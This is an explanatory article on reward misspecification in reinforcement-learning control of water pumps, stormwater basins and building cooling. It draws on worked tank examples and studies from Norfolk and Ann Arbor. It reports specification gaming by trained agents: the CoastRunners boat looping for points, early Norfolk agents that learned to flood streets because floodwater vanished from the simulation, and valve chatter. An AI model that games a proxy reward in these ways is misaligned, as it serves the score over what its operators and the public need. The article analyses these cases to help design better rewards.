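# Reward misspecification in reinforcement-learning control of water, energy and other physical infrastructure

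## How a learned controller runs a pump, valve or cooling plant

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. Researchers have used it to run pumps in water networks, valves in storm drains, chillers and heat pumps in buildings, power grids and traffic signals. The controller learns a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The designers write a reward function, a formula that gives the controller a number at each time step, and training looks for a policy that makes the sum of those numbers as large as possible.

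Designers and operators want many things from a water system or a cooling plant, which together make up the intended objective. The controller is trained on a proxy reward, a formula that stands in for this objective but usually captures only part of it. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering or ignoring the intended objective. Most documented cases in infrastructure come from simulation.

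Utilities have a practical reason to try learned control, since bigger pipes and basins cost more than most communities can pay. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020) describe instead fitting existing basins with sensors and adjustable valves and coordinating them during each storm. Rimer, Mullapudi and colleagues (2021), in *pystorms*, a software package for testing such controllers, trace the idea to the 1970s and credit its recent spread largely to cheap connected sensors.

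### The control loop

A single water tank is enough to show how such a controller works. The tank has an area of 100 square metres, and its level should stay between 1 and 5 metres. It starts at 3. Customers draw 25 cubic metres an hour. One pump, either on or off, delivers 50 cubic metres an hour and draws 20 kilowatts. An hour without the pump therefore lowers the level by a quarter of a metre, and an hour with it raises the level by the same amount. If the controller decides once an hour, each turn of the loop goes like this:

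1. A sensor reports the state, here the water level.
2. The policy maps that state to an action, pump on or pump off.
3. The plant responds, or a simulator does in its place, and the level rises or falls.
4. The reward function scores the result. For this tank the reward is minus the kilowatt-hours used, minus 100 for each hour below 1 metre. An hour of pumping costs 20 and an idle hour costs nothing, unless the level is too low.
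5. The learning algorithm uses that score to adjust the policy.

After training, engineers can drop the fifth step and run the policy as it stands, or let it keep adapting.

Real systems have more state variables and actions. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) models a working water utility with four pumps. The state includes the tank level, current consumption, the time of day, the month, the previous action and how long each pump has already run that day.

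In buildings, a learned controller often acts on the machinery indirectly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, lists four roles for a learned controller. It can tune an ordinary feedback loop, replace that loop and drive the valve or fan directly, work alongside an optimiser, or choose the setpoint, a target value that a lower-level controller then tries to hold. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of a setpoint controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller planned the heat pump's power, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in half-degree steps, so the software rounded each planned temperature and relied on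 the manufacturer's controls to reach it.

### Return and discounting

The reward scores a single step. Training maximises the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish, such as a storm or a day of pumping. Later rewards often count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onward, rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and all rewards in the episode count equally when it is 1.

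With hourly steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives eight hours after the next reward counts as about 92 in the present decision, far more than the 20 that an hour of pumping subtracts from the reward. With γ at 0.8, the penalty counts as about 17, and an hour of pumping to avoid it is no longer worthwhile. The length of the step also matters. Donâncio and colleagues use one-minute steps, so a γ of 0.99 would reduce the same penalty to less than 1.

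A short horizon does little harm in this tank, since the pump can raise the level at the last moment. It can do more harm in a storm basin. Mullapudi and colleagues give the example of a controller that holds water back in a basin early in a storm. The controller earns reward at first for protecting the channel downstream, but the stored water causes flooding upstream if the storm grows.

Many algorithms learn by estimating the return. Q-learning keeps a value q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the return to expect after taking that action in that state. After each step it corrects the estimate:

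q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the water in the tank is at 1 metre and the pump stays off. The level falls to 0.75 metres and the reward is −100. With α at 0.1, the estimate for "off at 1 metre" drops from 0 to −10. After enough visits, "on" has the higher value at that level, so the policy changes.

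The controller also has to try actions that it does not currently rate highly, so it chooses some at random, perhaps half the time early in training and 1% of the time at the end. A table is enough to store the values for the tank. But ten valves with ten positions each allow ten billion combinations of settings in every state, so larger systems replace the table with a neural network, an approach called deep reinforcement learning.

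### Why training happens in simulators

Random actions that are harmless in software are dangerous in a real sewer. Mullapudi and colleagues think it imprudent to let "a computer that learns by mistake" control a real watershed. Rimer and colleagues add that storms vary too much for engineers to compare control strategies easily on a live network.

Water researchers commonly train controllers on two free simulators from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The *Storm Water Management Model (SWMM)* computes how rain on a catchment becomes runoff, and how the runoff moves through pipes, storage basins, pumps and adjustable openings. EPANET simulates how drinking water moves through a distribution network. Its outputs include the flow in each pipe, the pressure at each junction, the level in each tank, the age of the water and the cost of pumping.

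Both programs accept simple control rules, but a learning algorithm needs to act at every time step. Mullapudi and colleagues therefore pause SWMM at each step, pass the levels and flows to an outside program, and feed its valve settings back before the simulation resumes. Each episode covers one full storm. In pystorms, this exchange takes a few lines of code.

Simulation speed limits how many episodes a controller can train on. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) report in *Gym4ReaL*, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, that one episode takes about 73 seconds on a town water network simulated in EPANET and a twentieth of a second on their model of a dam. At that rate, a thousand episodes on the town network would take about 20 hours. They also warn that a controller that performs well in their environments may not do so on a real system.

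Some controllers learn first from historical data instead of a simulator. Mulayim and colleagues took this approach because, they argue, building a detailed simulator for every house requires the engineering labour that learning was supposed to save. Donâncio and colleagues released three years of minute-by-minute records of human pump operation, which can be used in the same way. Live trials are still rare, and the best-known are in cooling plants. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies of building control had tested a controller in a real building.

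### Fixed rules and model predictive control

Pump stations conventionally use a fixed rule with two thresholds instead of a learned controller, and an engineer can read the rule and predict every action. For the tank, the rule might start the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stop it when the level reaches 4. If the level starts the day at 3 metres, the pump runs for 12 hours, uses 240 kilowatt-hours and leaves the level at 3 metres at the end of the day. The undiscounted return is −240.

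The weakness of this kind of rule is that it responds only to the present level. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, studied a sewer network in eastern China where two pumping stations follow such rules, though their pumps empty storage instead of filling it. In their SWMM simulations, the pumps started late, after the rain had raised the water level.

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to forecast the near future and searches for the best sequence of actions over that period. It applies only the first action, then repeats the search with new measurements. Tian and colleagues built an MPC controller as a benchmark. Every 10 minutes, it used SWMM to simulate the next 30 minutes and searched for the pump settings that would spill the least water. Across ten simulated storms, it cut flooding and overflow by 79% to 95% compared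 with the fixed rule.

That result somewhat overstates how well MPC would perform in practice. The researchers gave it the state of the entire network, which no sparse set of sensors could supply, and removed the limit on its search. Each decision took more than 1,000 seconds to compute, longer than the 10-minute interval it covered.

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation before the controller is used. According to *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025), a trained policy produces its action very quickly, while MPC solves a new problem at every step but can enforce constraints explicitly. A constraint is a limit on actions or outcomes that is separate from the reward, such as a maximum pump speed.

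A badly chosen formula can also cause problems for MPC, which optimises whatever its designers wrote down. In the Indiana house, the MPC and the learned controller optimised formulas of the same form, with a price on energy, a charge for peak demand and a penalty for each degree of discomfort. The researchers tuned the discomfort penalty partly by hand for both. The two methods also overlap, since this learned controller contained its own model and planner.

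### The proxy reward and the intended objective

The tank's reward covers energy and the lower limit on the level. An operator wants a good deal more. The utility that Donâncio and colleagues describe, together with ordinary practice, suggests at least the following:

- no overflow at the top of the tank
- a reserve for unexpected events such as a burst main (the utility keeps at least 3 metres in tanks that hold 10)
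- few pump starts, to spare the equipment
- regular turnover, so that the water stays fresh
- pumping when electricity is cheap, which is a different aim from using fewer kilowatt-hours
- adequate pressure for customers
- a reasonable level left over for the next day

Some of these goals conflict. A full tank provides the largest reserve, but the level has to fall for the water to stay fresh. The utility's staff balance the two by filling the tank before the daily peak in demand and letting it run down afterwards. The reward for the tank's controller has no term for reserve or freshness.

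The best-known example of a proxy going wrong is an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

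### Three failures that look alike

When a learned controller makes a bad decision, its behaviour alone may not show why. The reward may be wrong, the agent may have failed to learn, or the simulator may have modelled the plant poorly.

The boat is a clear case of a misspecified reward, because training succeeded and the agent was playing the same game it had trained on. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes such behaviour to misspecification of the intended task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A tank policy that lets the level hover just above 1 metre fits that description. It incurs no penalties, and more training will not raise the level, because the formula does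 not reward spare water.

An agent that has failed to learn scores badly on its own reward. A policy that never stops the pump has a daily return of −480, twice the cost of the two-threshold rule. One that never starts it leaves the water level below 1 metre for 16 hours of the day, for a return of −1,600. The reward already ranks both policies below the rule, so it did not cause the failure. Donâncio and colleagues argue that pump controllers can get stuck in this way because good operation means holding the same action for many steps, while random exploration keeps switching, so learning may settle too early on a poor policy. They do not measure this effect in an experiment.

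If the simulator is wrong, a policy can score well in training and badly on the plant, even with the same reward formula. Suppose the tank policy leaves the pump off at 1.25 metres because, in the simulator, an hour's demand lowers the level to exactly 1 metre. On a hot day, customers draw 35 cubic metres, the level drops to 0.9 metres and the penalty applies. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, attributes this gap to errors in the model from the start and to drift in the real machine while the simulator stays the same. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) adds mismatched sensor readings, oversimplified actions and delays between a command and its effect. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation transferred poorly to a physical test system, while one trained on that system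 could operate it, though not very well.

Two comparisons usually help identify why a learned controller performs badly. If the policy earns a lower return than a simple rule in the same simulator, learning has failed. If its return falls sharply between simulator and plant, the simulator is more likely to be at fault. If neither happens and the operators still object, the reward may be misspecified.

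These causes can overlap. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition an agent that exploits a simulator bug is also gaming its specification. Separating the causes is still useful for a pump station because they need different fixes. The accelerator survey recommends varying the simulator's parameters during training or fitting them to measurements from the real machine. Either could help the tank policy cope with a hot day, but neither would reward it for keeping water in reserve.

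## Goals that the reward leaves out, weights wrongly or measures in the wrong place

A reward can leave goals out, as the tank's does, or include the right goals but represent them wrongly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such faults into three types and explain them with examples from road traffic. All three have counterparts in water systems.

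A misweighted reward includes the right goals in the wrong proportions. A stormwater reward might penalize both flooding and the sediment that leaves a pond, but penalize sediment so heavily that the controller gets a higher reward for flooding a street than for letting dirty water into the river.

In an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average vehicle speed for congestion when the concern is journey time. The tank's reward has this error if the utility cares about its electricity bill, because the formula counts kilowatt-hours. *Real-Time Scheduling of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2023), a simulation study of a network based on one in California, uses a tariff of $0.1194 per kilowatt-hour at peak times and $0.0244 at other times. At those prices, an hour of pumping in the tank example costs about $2.39 at peak and $0.49 off-peak,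 but it subtracts 20 from the reward either way.

In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets, and a controller penalized only for flooding at its own pond may release water that floods a street elsewhere.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the rewards produced policies that did badly on the intended objective: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with a scope error. The researchers built only nine cases, too few to rank the types of error by danger, but these cases show that a misspecified reward can be harmless.

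The taxonomy has no separate category for a goal that the reward omits. Pan and colleagues class an epidemic reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error. Mathematically, the omission could be treated as misweighting, with a weight of zero, but they reserve that term for rewards that include all the right goals.

### Pump starts in the tank example

The tank needs 12 hours of pumping a day, and the reward has no term for the wear that each pump start causes. One schedule alternates six hours of pumping with six hours of rest, so the pump starts twice a day and the level moves between 3 and 4.5 metres. Another schedule runs the pump every other hour, so the pump starts 12 times a day and the level moves between 3 and 3.25 metres.

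Both schedules use 240 kilowatt-hours and keep the level well above 1 metre, so both have an undiscounted return of −240. Because the returns are equal, which schedule the agent learns may depend on random exploration.

Suppose the designers then decide to protect the reserve, and subtract 10 every hour for each metre between the level and 3 metres.

| | Two six-hour blocks | Twelve one-hour runs |
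|---|---|---|
| Pump starts | 2 | 12 |
| Energy used | 240 kWh | 240 kWh |
| Original return | −240 | −240 |
| Mean distance from 3 metres | 0.75 m | 0.125 m |
| Return with the level term | −420 | −270 |

The designers added the term to make the supply safer, but at any positive weight it gives the higher return to the schedule that is harder on the pump. Better timing narrows the gap but does not close it. If the first six-hour block begins three hours into the day, the level swings between 2.25 and 3.75 metres, and the mean distance is 0.375 metres, still three times the figure for hourly switching.

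Six two-hour runs a day, timed to keep the level between 2.75 and 3.25 metres, earn the same return as twelve starts, because both average 0.125 metres from the target. The level term therefore penalises a schedule with two starts more heavily, but doesn't distinguish six starts from twelve. Shorter time steps make the problem worse. With a decision every 15 minutes, the pump can keep the level within about 6 centimetres of the target, but only by starting at least 24 times a day.

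Adding a penalty for each start fixes the omission, but the designers then have to choose its size. If the level term stays at 10, the best 12-hour schedule has six starts when the penalty is 5 per start, three when it is 20 and two when it is 40. The right penalty depends on how much a start shortens the life of that particular pump. Maintenance costs are hard to quantify, so engineers who optimise pump schedules often use the number of switches as a proxy.

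Another weakness of the level term is that it rewards a means as if it were an end. A utility wants the 3 metres of water as a reserve, but the term gives a reward every hour for holding the level near 3 metres. Filling and emptying the tank each day to keep the water fresh would lose reward in both halves of the cycle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake in an abstract mathematical model, which does not represent a water system. In its main example, the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step on the way to a goal. The reward for reaching the goal is far larger, but a long unrewarded period follows, so the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate step permanently.

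### What published pump rewards include

Published rewards for drinking-water pumps have similar gaps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth, 2020) describes an agent trained to set pump speeds in two simulated networks. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator built from a utility's records of six pump and valve stations and six reservoirs. *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning*, a teaching example from the software company MathWorks, has three pumps and one tank. The table compares the reward formulas from these three sources with those from the California-based study and the town network of Salaorni and colleagues, all for controllers that ran in simulation.

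| Source | What the formula counts | Pump switching | Water turnover | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajgató and colleagues | Pressure, pump efficiency, flow into and out of tanks | No | Penalised | Yes |
| *Real-Time Scheduling of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* | Energy cost, hydraulic limits, water lost from the tanks over the day | No | No | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | Tank-level limits, energy cost | No, but a later version caps it | No | No |
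| Salaorni and colleagues | Share of demand met, risk of overflow | No | No | No direct term |
| MathWorks | Number of pumps running, nearly full or nearly empty tank | No | No | No |

None of the five formulas has a term for switching or one that encourages turnover. The formula from Hajgató and colleagues discourages turnover, because it lowers the score whenever water flows into or out of a tank. They call this a simplification and suggest target flows as a replacement. *Real-Time Scheduling of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* criticises the method for giving up the tanks' storage capacity. Hajgató and colleagues say they chose the weights "arbitrarily", with 8/16 for pressure, 5/16 for efficiency and 3/16 for tank flow. The missing switching term is easier to defend in their case, because they were looking for the best pump speeds at a single moment of demand, not a schedule for the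 day.

Patel and colleagues ran into the switching problem in simulation. Their reward weights keeping tank levels within limits at 0.7 and energy cost at 0.3. As printed, the formula adds the energy cost instead of subtracting it, but this is probably a misprint, since the trained agent saved money. The agent could change its settings every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The researchers judged its control too uneven, with frequent and substantial changes that could cause unforeseen problems in the system.

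They responded by allowing a change only every two hours, or at most 12 a day. The cap made the control smoother but worsened performance on the goals that the reward did include. In 40 test cases, the agent without the cap had 80% fewer level violations than the historical operation and saved 0.56% on energy. With the cap, it had 60% fewer violations and saved 0.25%.

In an earlier comparison by the same team across 330 test cases, an agent rewarded only for tank levels reduced violations by 93% but raised energy costs by 1.1%. With an energy term added to the reward, the agent cut energy costs by 0.2% and violations by 87%.

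The MathWorks example compares its trained agent with a simple baseline controller using the same reward as in training, and the agent scores higher. That comparison could not reveal excessive pump switching, because the reward has no term for it. The example also measures power consumption by the number of pumps running. One pump supplies 164 cubic metres an hour, two supply 279 and three supply 344. Each extra pump adds less than the one before, so the number of pumps may be a poor guide to the electricity they draw.

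Rewards designed for other systems do include equipment wear. Salaorni and colleagues leave it out of their water-network reward, but their reward for a small power grid subtracts the cost of battery degradation, and their currency-trading reward subtracts a fee whenever the agent changes position. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), the reward for controlling industrial air compressors penalizes exceeding the manufacturer's limit on starts per hour. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a reward for a university's cooling plant that discourages frequent switching but gives this lower priority than the plant's hard constraints.

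When designers add a penalty for wear to the reward, they may also need to relax another goal. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learned controllers, one with a degradation penalty in its reward and one without, for a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. For the controller with the penalty, the designers also reduced the weights on short-term errors in following the power schedule, so that it had more freedom to vary the pump's speed and reduce wear.

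### Local rules and total flooding in Norfolk

Scope errors can occur without any learning. In *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of coastal urban stormwater systems to mitigate flooding*, Bowes, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated a low-lying neighbourhood of Norfolk, Virginia, in SWMM. The neighbourhood has one retention pond, and they added a second to the model. They replaced the ponds' fixed outlets with adjustable valves and ran several controllers on weather and tide records from 2010 to 2019.

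Two of the controllers followed hand-written rules, applied to each pond separately. A detention rule drained the pond before a large forecast storm, held the new runoff for 24 hours so that sediment could settle, and then released it. A sediment rule kept the valve closed while suspended solids were above 1 milligram per litre. Both rules opened the valve anyway if the pond itself was flooding or about to flood.

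The other three controllers were learned policies that used information from both ponds, and their rewards counted flooding across the whole system. One policy's reward covered flooding and target pond depths. The other two shared a reward that added sediment; one was trained from scratch, and the other had already learned to reduce flooding. The table gives each controller's results relative to the same ponds without active control.

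| Controller | Total flooding | Sediment leaving the ponds |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rule | +9.0% | −28% |
| Sediment rule | +12.0% | −66% |
| Agent rewarded for flooding and depth | −4.0% | −15% |
| Agent also rewarded for sediment, from scratch | +16.8% | −89% |
| Agent also rewarded for sediment, pre-trained | +4.9% | −51% |

Both rules cleaned the water but increased flooding. Bowes and colleagues attribute the extra flooding to uncoordinated releases, because each rule controlled its own pond with little regard for the rest of the system. An engineer who checked only one pond could have found its rule sensible.

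Part of the increase in flooding might result from removing sediment, since water held while sediment settles takes up storage. For the detention rule, there is evidence against that explanation, because the pre-trained agent removed more sediment than the rule did, with less flooding. The comparison with the sediment rule is less clear, because that rule removed more sediment than the agent. The study also gave the detention rule and the agents perfect forecasts, which no real controller would have. The 5% reduction in flooding that the abstract reports for the pre-trained agent is relative to the two rules, and the agent had 4.9% more flooding than the uncontrolled ponds.

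The detention rule also contains an ontological error, since it uses time in the pond as a proxy for clean water. After a long dry spell, runoff carries more sediment and needs longer to settle. At the existing pond, the detention rule cut sediment by 49%, while the sediment rule, which measured the solids directly, cut it by 96%. The rules differed in other ways too, so the choice of measurement may not explain the whole gap.

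A system-wide reward did not guarantee less flooding. The two agents with a sediment term had the same reward formula, but flooding rose by 16.8% with one and 4.9% with the other. Bowes and colleagues suggest that learning becomes harder as more goals are added. Comparing the two agents' returns under that formula would help show whether the agent trained from scratch had failed to learn or the reward weights were wrong.

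The reward for the agent with no sediment term also limited when flooding counted: the forecast for the next 24 hours had to show at least 12.7 millimetres of rain. Otherwise, the reward scored only the depth of the ponds, so it would not have penalised flooding at the end of a storm, when little more rain was forecast. The agent still reduced total flooding despite this gap.

In early training runs, agents could learn to cause floods when the reward weighted sediment much more heavily than flooding. In this SWMM model, water that floods out of the drains disappears from the simulation along with its sediment, whereas on a real street it would flow back into the drains. With those weights, removing sediment by flooding raised the reward by more than the flooding penalty lowered it.

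Leaving a goal out of the reward can be reasonable. Bowes and colleagues considered a small penalty for each valve movement, but noted that a city might not want to discourage movements that make the system work better. Holding back sediment also means dredging the ponds more often, but the researchers doubted that a cost that builds up so slowly could usefully guide a controller that acts several times an hour.

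### A theorem about omitted goals

The tank and the Norfolk ponds are single cases, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked more generally when an incomplete reward must lead to a bad outcome. Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which people want more of. A utility function U(s) measures people's overall satisfaction. Because the attributes share limited resources, they must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value, or floor. The incomplete reward, called the proxy, includes only J of the attributes, with J < L.

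Their first theorem is that if the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and optimisation settles at a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which could then be used to raise an attribute the proxy does include. That would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

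Suppose a water utility has four goals: low cost, steady pressure, fresh water and long pump life. Its total score is the sum of its scores on the four goals, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same form of limit in an example about online recommendations. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each goal. If scores cannot fall below zero, maximizing a reward that includes only cost and pressure, equally weighted, raises those two scores to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

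Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its floor is not always disastrous, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (here, closed and limited in every direction). Then, for any u, however low, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails. One set of sufficient conditions for compactness includes diminishing returns, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

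Water networks only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource, but some goals do not. In the original tank example, starting the pump twice uses as much energy as starting it twelve times, so the agent gains no reward from wearing out the pump. Competition appears only when the designers add the level term, because holding the level very close to 3 metres requires more starts. Goals can also support each other. The Norfolk agent reduced sediment by 15% even though its reward had no sediment term.

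The assumption that more is always better can also fail. Raising the level of a tank adds reserve, but eventually the tank overflows. An analyst could avoid this problem by using attributes such as "freshness" or "freedom from overflow" instead of the level.

Physical limits bound how badly a controller can perform on each goal. A tank cannot fall below empty, and a pump switched at most once an hour cannot start more than 12 times a day. Whether the worst case is bad enough to matter depends on the goal. An empty tank cuts off customers, while 12 starts a day may be tolerable for a robust pump.

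The theorems also assume that optimisation pushes the proxy to its limit, but a trained agent usually stops short of that. The Norfolk agents trained for 100,000 to 150,000 steps on one month of weather, and they may not have found the best policy for their rewards.

Finally, the proxy has to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining utility if they revise the proxy at regular intervals and know which attributes matter most at each revision. This holds as long as optimisation wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. A water utility could count pump starts in its daily logs and add a penalty for them within weeks. It would take longer to notice stale water in a distant tank unless someone was already sampling it.

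## One stormwater basin trained with three reward functions

Mullapudi and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated stormwater basin using three reward functions, each more detailed than the last. They kept the basin and the storm the same and compared what the agents learned to do.

### The basin and the training storm

The model covers 4 square kilometres of Ann Arbor, Michigan, where runoff passes through 11 connected basins. The team had already fitted the real catchment with wireless sensors and valves, but ran these experiments only in SWMM. The agent controlled basin 1, which lies at the catchment's outlet and receives all of its runoff. It observed the basin's water depth and set one valve anywhere from closed to fully open in steps of 1%. The other ten basins drained without control.

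The agents trained on a single storm, expected about once in 25 years, with 63.5 millimetres of rain in six hours. It produces about 3,670 cubic metres of runoff and a peak flow of 0.35 cubic metres a second at the outlet. The agents were meant to keep the water depth below 3.5 metres, where the basin floods, and the outflow no higher than 0.10 cubic metres a second, to protect the channel downstream from flooding and erosion. The researchers also set an operating goal of 2 metres for the depth, which only the third reward uses.

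### The three formulas

In the formulas below, f is the outflow in cubic metres a second and h is the depth in metres. The first reward follows the pattern of a classic exercise in which an agent balances a pole, with a point for success and a point off for failure:

r₁ = +1 if f ≤ 0.10, −1 if f > 0.10, and −10 if h > 3.5

The second reward replaces the steps with a smooth curve:

r₂ = −400 (f − 0.05)(f − 0.15)

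The reward peaks at 1 when the outflow is exactly 0.10, falls to zero at 0.05 and 0.15, and is −3 at outflows of 0 and 0.20. It has no term for depth. The researchers expected the penalty on low outflow to discourage the agent from holding too much water.

The paper gives the third reward as four separate cases, which simplify to:

r₃ = 2 − k h − 10 × max(0, f − 0.10)

Here k is 0.25 when the depth is below 2 metres and 1.5 when it is 2 metres or more. The reward is highest when the basin is empty. The researchers intended this reward to make the agent drain the basin as fast as it could without exceeding the limits.

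### What the agents did

The researchers replayed the highest-scoring training episode for each reward.

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow (m³/s) | Jumps between 0 and 0.18 | Below 0.14 for most of the storm | Steady, near 0.15 |
| Valve | Opens and closes rapidly from mid-storm | Opens and closes in short bursts near the end | 54% open throughout |
| Average reward in training | Did not settle | Did not settle | Settled after 3,500 episodes |

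The first agent held back more water than the uncontrolled basin and lowered the peak flow, but it generally failed to keep the outflow below 0.10. From the middle of the storm, it kept the depth nearly constant by repeatedly opening the valve very briefly, a rapid switching that engineers call chatter. The researchers note that nobody could operate a real stormwater system this way.

The third agent produced the flat outflow the researchers wanted. The volume leaving the basin also fell by half, because more of the stored water soaked into the ground. The same agent controlled three other basins in the network without retraining.

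None of the three agents kept the outflow within 0.10. The researchers preferred the third largely because its flow was smooth, but smoothness is not part of the stated objective, and none of the reward formulas has a term for valve movement. Under the first reward, the third agent's steady flow of 0.15 would earn −1 at every step, the same as the uncontrolled peak. The third agent also held its valve still, so in this storm a fixed outlet the size of that valve opening would have worked just as well.

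### Why the third agent exceeded the flow limit

Mullapudi and colleagues say the flow was 0.15 because a valve with 1% steps cannot match a target flow exactly and because the agent had to balance the outflow against the risk of flooding.

Coarse valve steps can explain only a small part of the gap. At a given depth, outflow is roughly proportional to the opening, so if 54% gives 0.15, each 1% step changes the flow by about 0.003, and the agent exceeded the limit by 0.05. A setting near 36% would have brought the flow much closer to 0.10, though a smaller opening also raises the depth, which increases the flow slightly.

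The balance against depth is a better explanation, and the published constants show how the reward strikes it:

- An outflow of 0.15 instead of 0.10 costs 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a step.
- When the depth reaches 2 metres, the depth penalty jumps from 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to 1.5 × 2 = 3, an extra cost of 2.5 a step.
- The outflow would have to reach 0.35 to cost as much as that jump, because 10 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 2.5.

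The storm's uncontrolled peak is also 0.35. By this calculation, one step at a depth of 2 metres incurs the same penalty as letting the full peak through for one step, or as five steps at a flow of 0.15. The penalty for exceeding the flow limit is therefore small compared with the penalty for reaching 2 metres, even though the basin does not flood until 3.5 metres.

That comparison matters only if holding the flow to 0.10 would have brought the water to 2 metres. Below that depth, each extra metre of water reduces the reward by just 0.25 a step, so the lower flow scores better. Releasing 0.10 instead of 0.15 would store another 180 cubic metres every hour. Running the storm once with the valve set to hold 0.10 would show whether the water gets that deep. If it does, the reward led the agent to exceed the flow limit to protect an operating goal, with 1.5 metres of storage still unused. If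 the water stays below 2 metres, the third agent missed a better policy under its own reward.

### Two explanations for the chatter

Mullapudi and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the first agent's chatter, a misspecified reward or a failure to learn. They write that the agent may have converged on a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve even though a better one exists. But more training did not seem to help, so they also suggest that the reward formula may have no stable solution. They argue that a neural network can exploit an overly simple objective through sudden or unintuitive actions.

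The formulas provide some evidence. The table below uses the published constants to compare a steady outflow with pulses that release the same volume. It omits the third reward's depth term because the depth would be nearly the same in both cases.

| Outflow pattern (m³/s) | Average outflow | First reward per step | Second reward per step | Third reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.12 | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.84 | 1.80 |
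| 0.18 for two steps in three, then 0 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −2.04 | 1.47 |
| Steady 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.18 every other step, otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −2.28 | 1.60 |

Pulses earn more than steady flow only under the first reward, and only when the basin has to release more than the limit of 0.10 on average. That reward subtracts the same amount for a flow of 0.11 as for 0.35, so the agent loses least by releasing the water in a few large pulses and closing the valve in between.

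That case is plausible because the storm's runoff averages about 0.17 cubic metres a second over the six hours of rain, so an agent that keeps the depth constant has to release more than 0.10 for much of that time. Releasing the same volume in pulses of 0.18 also incurs about 17% fewer penalised steps than releasing it at a steady 0.15. The chattering policy therefore scores better on the first reward than the smooth one the researchers preferred.

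The agent could instead have let the basin fill, because the first reward does not penalise depth until the water passes 3.5 metres. A steady release of 0.10 earns +1 at every step, the highest reward available, but would require storing about 1,500 cubic metres. If basin 1 can hold that much, chatter was a poor policy even under the first reward, and the agent failed to learn a better one.

The second agent's late bursts are easier to diagnose. Its reward is a downward-opening parabola, so a steady flow always earns more than pulses with the same average. The agent therefore had no incentive to switch the valve rapidly, which suggests that it failed to learn. The researchers also acknowledge that it may not yet have found a better strategy.

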